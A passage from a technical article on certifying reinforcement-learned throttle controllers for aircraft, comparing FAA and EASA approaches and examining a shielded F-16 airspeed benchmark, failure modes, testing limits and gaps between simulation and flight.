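- the network's structure, its purpose and the conditions in which it would operate;
- the training data, where they came from, and the training procedure;
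- test results for accuracy, reliability and the other requirements.

The FAA and Collins then agreed on a means of compliance, a way of showing that the network meets the regulations, and recorded it in an approved issue paper. It applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum standards for types of equipment. (One of the three authors of this account, Cofer, works for Collins.)

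Only part of this would apply to a throttle network. The same three groups of evidence would be useful, but Collins had a conventional algorithm to supply correct answers, which a throttle network may lack. A pilot also has time to reject a poor altitude suggestion, while a throttle network acts ten times a second.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics for which it expects requirements and evidence. Applying them to a throttle policy shows how far they, too, assume right answers:

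| Characteristic | What it could mean for a throttle policy |
|---|---|
| Precision, or agreement with the expected output | No expected throttle position exists to compare with |
| Behaviour inside and outside the design domain | What it commands in icing, for example, if training left ice out |
| Expected error | Average speed error over a flight, instead of throttle error |
| Level of confidence | A confidence interval for the share of flights that meet the requirement |
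| Sensitivity to small input changes | How far a 2 ft/s airspeed error moves the throttle |
| Completeness of data | Examples across all valid speeds, power settings, weights and so on |

Sensitivity is easy to calculate for the one-neuron throttle law used earlier. Its output changes by 0.05 for each ft/s of airspeed, so an error of 2 ft/s moves the throttle by 0.1 and changes the example aircraft's acceleration by 0.7 ft/s². Completeness quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added. A grid of 200 speeds and 100 power settings has 20,000 points, and adding ten values each for weight, altitude, flap setting and load factor raises this to 200 million.

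*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026), an FAA-sponsored study, assesses runtime assurance and contingency management (planning what the aircraft does when something goes wrong) as ways to reduce the risk. It recommends new standards and certification processes specifically for AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. These recommendations go further than the roadmap, which prefers existing processes, but they are research recommendations and not FAA policy. The work ended in September 2024, before EASA's latest proposals.

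### What separates the two routes

EASA relies more on general guidance and the FAA more on individual projects, but their approaches overlap. EASA also approves early applications case by case, using special conditions and certification review items, which serve much the same purpose as the FAA's issue papers. The FAA encourages industry to write common standards. Both authorities want to begin with frozen networks in less critical functions.

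European applicants can see in advance what EASA is likely to ask for, but the concept paper has been narrow in scope and did not cover reinforcement learning until June 2026. American applicants can propose any function now, but they can learn less from an agreement reached for an earlier product. Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more detailed papers on common uses, and warn that satisfying two different processes could make some products uneconomic.

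The authorities also differ over ED-324. EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rule-making, and the delay from June to December adds to that concern. The FAA thinks the standard focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on the network they deliver. The FAA's emphasis is attractive for a throttle policy because engineers can test a finished policy without deciding whether its training data had correct labels. But test flights can miss a rare failure whose cause engineers could find by checking the reward and simulator.

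### Learned functions approved so far

The product closest to approval in public accounts is PilotEye, which detects other aircraft in camera images. Daedalean developed it with the avionics manufacturer Avidyne, along with a helicopter version called Ailumina Vista. Both are aimed at DAL C, and the FAA and EASA are reviewing them together. According to a sponsored article in AIN (2025), the authorities had completed two of four audits by June 2025, and the company expected certification by the end of the year.

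In October 2025, AOPA reported that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified in civil aviation. EASA's AI programme manager said a traffic-detection system could "potentially" be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. It is unclear whether that happened. In July 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still described certification of narrow functions as a future step and named no approved system.

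The Collins agreement is a firmer result, but it settles how to show compliance and doesn't approve a product for installation. PilotEye reports traffic and the Collins network suggests an altitude, but neither commands thrust, and a pilot decides how to act on the output. The X-62A's flights under learned controllers were military experiments and don't amount to civil approval.

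## From the benchmark to a certifiable speed controller

There is no public record of a civil authority approving a learned function that commands thrust, so there is little precedent for putting the shielded F-16 controller into an airliner. Even conventional speed control can fall outside existing rules. When Honda included a system for holding cruise speed in its HA-420 business jet, the FAA (2015) found that the regulations for that type of aircraft lacked adequate safety standards for it and wrote extra requirements, partly by adapting the airliner rule on flight guidance.

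Beirami and Islam built a research benchmark and never offered it for approval. This table compares it with what an applicant would need:

| | F-16 benchmark | Certified speed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft model | Only airspeed and engine power vary | Speed, pitch and height affect each other, in wind shear, in ice and at changing weight |
| Airspeed measurement | One value, with noise in the harder tests | Several sources, and a planned response when they freeze, fail or disagree |
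| Engine | One engine with a lag, plus a throttle cap and rate limit in the harder tests | Slow spool-up, engine operating limits and the failure of one engine |
| Requirement | Airspeed within 2 to 5 percent of the setpoint for the last 5 to 10 seconds | Tracking, speed limits, failures, alerts and mode displays, for the whole flight |
| Processor and software | A Python simulation that waits for each answer | A flight computer that always answers in time, with software developed to the required assurance level |
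| Independence | Network and shield use the same measurements | No single failure defeats both |
| Crew | None | Sees what is controlling speed and can override it with one hand |

### Situations the benchmark can't produce

The FAA wants manufacturers to assess low-speed protection in four situations:

- an engine failure in high-altitude cruise;
- an engine failure at low altitude, as the aircraft levels off from a climb;
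- a climb at a selected vertical speed that the engines can't sustain;
- an approach on which the crew mishandles the speed.

A throttle cap can imitate some of the thrust loss in cruise. The other three involve climbing or descending, which the two-variable model can't represent.

Climbs are a particular problem for a throttle shield. In level flight, the example aircraft used earlier gains 4 ft/s each second at full thrust. By the energy equation, climbing at 1,000 feet per minute at 500 ft/s reduces that acceleration by 1.1 ft/s², and climbing at about 3,700 feet per minute reduces it to zero. In a steeper climb the aircraft slows down even at full throttle, so the applicant would have to give the shield some authority over pitch or show that something else will lower the nose in time.

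Wind shear, a rapid change of wind along the flight path, has a similar effect. A headwind that drops by 20 knots over ten seconds reduces airspeed by 3.4 ft/s each second, nearly as much as full thrust can restore.

Ice is harder to notice because a good speed controller compensates for it. If ice adds enough drag to slow the example aircraft by another 1 ft/s each second, the throttle needed for steady flight rises from 43 to 57 percent. The airspeed stays on target and the shield doesn't intervene, but the acceleration available at full thrust has fallen by a quarter. The FAA warns that an autopilot can mask the effects of ice in this way until it disengages and leaves the pilot with an aircraft that is difficult to handle. Similarly, when one engine of a twin fails, the autopilot may bank to compensate while the automatic throttle makes the imbalance worse, so the FAA suggests an alert.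 The F-16 has only one engine, so its benchmark can't test this.

The FAA's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) covers performance, safety, protection against failures, alerts and mode displays. Beirami and Islam's formula partly covers performance.

### When the network and the shield fail together

Hobbs and colleagues analysed the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which the network, the shield, a separate monitor of the flight limits and the pilot all receive the same reports from the airframe. A wrong report can therefore mislead all four. The F-16 network and its shield also use the same airspeed and engine-power readings.

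Suppose ice blocks the airspeed probe in level flight and the reading freezes at 500 ft/s. The one-neuron throttle law used earlier then holds the throttle at 40 percent, below the 43 percent that steady flight needs. The example aircraft loses 0.2 ft/s each second and reaches its 420 ft/s floor in under seven minutes. The shield receives a reading of 500 ft/s the whole time, so it never intervenes.

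A second probe of the same kind may ice up too, so a better check would use a different physical measurement. Slowing from 500 to 420 ft/s in level flight raises the required lift coefficient by 42 percent, which noticeably increases the angle of attack. A shield could estimate airspeed from the angle of attack, weight and load factor. The estimate wouldn't be fully independent, because ice on the wing changes how much lift each angle produces.

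A network and its shield can also rely on the same wrong model. Beirami and Islam trained the network and fitted the shield's predictor in the same simulator. If the simulated aircraft slows down faster than a real one would, as its settling times suggest, the predictor's forecasts won't show that the network is closing the throttle too late.

If the shield and the learned controller share a computer, they could also fail together, since a crash or an overload could stop both. Hobbs and colleagues require a faulty shield to send an error signal that automatically switches control to the safety pilot. An airliner's crew may not be ready to take over that suddenly, so a shielded throttle would need a backup that can run without the shield's computer.

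### How far testing can go

The conformal shield passed all 20 of its nominal flights. At 95 percent confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent per flight, because a controller that failed that often would have a 5 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. This limit is one-sided, and the two-sided intervals used earlier would give 17 percent. The flights total only 20 minutes, so the result is compatible with a rate of nine failures per hour.

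The limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one in a billion hours. To support it with testing alone, engineers would need

−ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take 1,000 years. One failure along the way would raise the total to 4.7 billion hours, and a significant change to the software would restart the count. (Hobbs and colleagues' hazard analysis mentions "hundreds of billions of hours", but the study it cites counts miles driven by autonomous cars.)

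Simulation could supply the hours. If one throttle decision takes 10 microseconds to simulate, 1,000 processor cores could fly the two-variable model for three billion hours in under two weeks. However, the result would apply only to the model. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator omits a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours, that possibility alone adds an expected rate of one fault per 100,000 hours, 10,000 times the limit. Simulating more hours would not reduce that rate.

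Most of the safety argument must instead rest on proof, architecture and development process. A proof about a shield covers every state in its model, and engineers can measure the quantities it depends on, such as engine lag, in a few hours of flying. A good architecture can combine parts with modest failure rates into a system with a much lower one. If the network endangers the aircraft once in 10,000 hours, and the shield fails to respond on one such occasion in 100,000, the combined rate is one in a billion hours. Supporting those two figures by testing takes about 30,000 hours and 300,000 trials, which is feasible on the ground. But multiplying the rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If a frozen airspeed reading disables both the network and the shield once in a million hours, the combined rate is 1,000 times the limit, however good each part is. Failure rates for hardware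 don't cover mistakes in the requirements and design, so finding those takes a disciplined development process.

The FAA divides the work the same way for conventional systems. It expects analysis to support the probabilities of most failure conditions, and it doesn't ask for flight demonstrations of failures projected to occur less than once in 10 million hours. Flight and simulator tests are for questions that are hard to answer by analysis, such as how severe a failure is and whether pilots recognise it.

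In those tests, the pilot has to wait three seconds in cruise, or one second on approach, before recovering, to represent a normal reaction time. An example aircraft already at idle loses 9 ft/s during the three-second delay and another 1.5 ft/s while the engine spools up. But the delay starts only when the pilot recognises the failure, which the pilots of flight 1951 were slow to do.

Testers also have to override the automatic throttle with one hand while flying with the other. This must not create a hazard, either during the override or after the pilot lets go of the levers. A shield that treated the pilot's movement as a dangerous command and reversed it would fail this test.

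### Earning credit for simulation

Manufacturers need simulators because some tests are too dangerous to fly. The FAA neither requires nor recommends flying into severe wind shear or severe turbulence to test a flight guidance system, and prefers a simulator for these conditions. The simulator's fidelity must match the certification credit the manufacturer wants, and the manufacturer should agree with the FAA on its use.

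The guidance is most specific about simulators for head-up displays, which project flight information into the pilot's forward view. Among the things to validate are

- the estimates of how the aircraft's forces and moments change with its motion;
- any simplifications in the equations of motion;
- the response to the controls and the aircraft's performance, both compared with flight-test results;
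- the response to disturbances and failures, such as the loss of an engine.

The F-16 benchmark would earn little credit by these standards. Its equations of motion are so simplified that the aircraft can't pitch, and Beirami and Islam don't compare its speed responses with flight data. The full 16-variable AeroBench model would be a better start, but it would still need models of sensors, actuators and wind, and a comparison with a real aircraft.

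### Measured gaps between simulation and flight

The gap between a learned controller's behaviour in simulation and in real flight varies considerably between experiments. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs Using Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), a simulation study that used the same training algorithm as the F-16 work, called the size of this gap "a central unanswered question". Two years later, the same research group, Bøhn and colleagues, flew a learned controller on a 3.8-kilogram drone and reported the results in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*.

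The drone initially oscillated so much, especially in pitch, that Bøhn and colleagues had to halve the network's commands to keep it in the air. The simulator had shown no such oscillation, and they suspected that the simulated drone had too much pitch damping. Cutting that damping to a tenth reduced the oscillation somewhat, but a significant amount remained. Training with a delay of 100 milliseconds between command and response almost eliminated it. They had estimated the real delay at about 10 milliseconds and still believe that 100 is far too high, so they have not fully explained the cause of the oscillation.

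The drone also held its angles with a constant error that didn't appear in simulation, and none of the changes to the controller removed it completely. It rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the simulated propeller produced too much torque and the network had learned to counteract it. In strong wind, the controller trained with the longer delay still responded about as well as a standard autopilot. The group had previously trained networks in simulation to control airspeed too, but in these flights a pilot or a conventional autopilot controlled the throttle.

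By contrast, *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) reports no constant error in either simulation or experiment, but a measure that gives more weight to later errors was 35 to 60 percent higher in the experiments than in simulation. Both studies gave the network a running sum of past errors to help it remove constant ones, so including that input doesn't guarantee their removal. For a throttle controller holding 500 ft/s, a constant error of 5 ft/s would use up half of the 2 percent band.

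An average similarity between simulation and flight can also be misleading. *A Learning-based Quadcopter Controller with Extreme Adaptation* (2024) compared simulated and real tracking errors on circular flights at three speeds and found a correlation of 0.652, so the simulated errors account for about 43 percent of the variation in the real ones. The correlation also doesn't show whether the errors are similar in size, since it would be perfect even if every real error were twice the simulated one.

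Four of the eight trials in the first campaign on the Citation business jet failed, although the aircraft's model was based on years of flight data. Konatala and colleagues let the pitch damping vary by up to 10 percent when they searched for the worst modelling errors. That range may be fair for a well-measured jet, but the drone experiments show that a range chosen without flight data could be much too narrow.

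Engineers sometimes can't tell which part of a system caused a failure. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes trouble intercepting a real aircraft, when it was unclear whether the fault lay in the network or in the camera system that tracked the target. The researchers replaced the real target with a virtual one, and the network then flew much as it had in simulation. The test also exposed a gap in the network's training, where every flight had ended at the target. In three of six real flights at a stationary virtual target, the interceptor flew through it and then manoeuvred aggressively to find it again. Similarly, the F-16 network's training flights all lasted 60 seconds, so they couldn't reveal an oscillation that takes several minutes to build up.

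*How to Train your Quadrotor* (2020) describes two measurements that would suit a throttle. One feeds the commands recorded in a real flight into the simulator and compares the resulting motion. The other gives the controller the same targets in simulation and flight. Suppose the real aircraft gains only 3 ft/s each second at full thrust, where the simulator assumes 4:

| Test | Real aircraft | Simulator |
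|---|---|---|
| Replay the 50 percent throttle recorded in steady flight | Holds its speed | Gains 5 ft/s in 10 seconds |
| Let the one-neuron law hold 500 ft/s | Settles at 498.0 ft/s | Settles at 499.4 ft/s |

When the controller is active, its corrections hide most of the modelling error. This simulator could therefore pass a test of speed tracking alone, even though the weaker engine raises the margin the shield needs at idle from 1.5 to 1.8 ft/s. Engineers need the replay to find such errors and the test with the controller active to see how those errors affect tracking.

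### An order for the remaining work

It makes sense to start with the work that everything else depends on and leave the most expensive tests until last:

| Step | Work | What a shield changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess the hazards and agree the requirements with the authority | Adds rules for intervening and releasing control, and limits on missed and needless interventions |
| 2 | Choose the sensors, computers and backup | Adds an independent speed measurement, a switch and a verified backup |
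| 3 | Measure drag, engine response and delays in flight, and correct the simulator | Leaves the work unchanged, but the shield's proof now depends on it |
| 4 | Prove that the protection works | Makes this easier, because the proof can leave out the network |
| 5 | Train, freeze and test the network | Makes this easier if the authority accepts a lower assurance level |
| 6 | Test the flight software, first in simulation and then on the flight computer | Adds software and a tighter time limit |
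| 7 | Fly the controller in normal conditions | Adds tests of the shield, but makes the network's tests safer |
| 8 | Test ice, engine failures and the crew's responses | Leaves the ice and engine tests largely unchanged, and adds modes for the crew to understand |

According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, teams preparing learned controllers for the X-62A followed a similar sequence before live flight, moving from software in simulation to tests that included flight hardware. A later US programme plans to use F-16s in their ordinary operational configuration and feed the network from the aircraft's own sensors, which would test it against the measurement problems that the X-62A flights avoided.

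In step 7, the shield should be flight-tested before the network. Hobbs and colleagues planned separate tests in which a scripted controller replaces the network. A script can close the throttle at a chosen moment on every run, whereas a good network might never trigger the shield. The team could also set the speed floor at 470 ft/s for these flights, so that a failed intervention would still leave the aircraft 50 ft/s above the real limit. Singletary and colleagues used a human pilot in a similar role when they tested their shield on an F-16.

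If engineers retrain the network, they have to repeat much of the testing from step 5 onwards, but a proof that makes no assumptions about the network still holds. Beirami and Islam's conformal shield, however, would need a new set of calibration flights, because its error margin comes from flights of one particular network.
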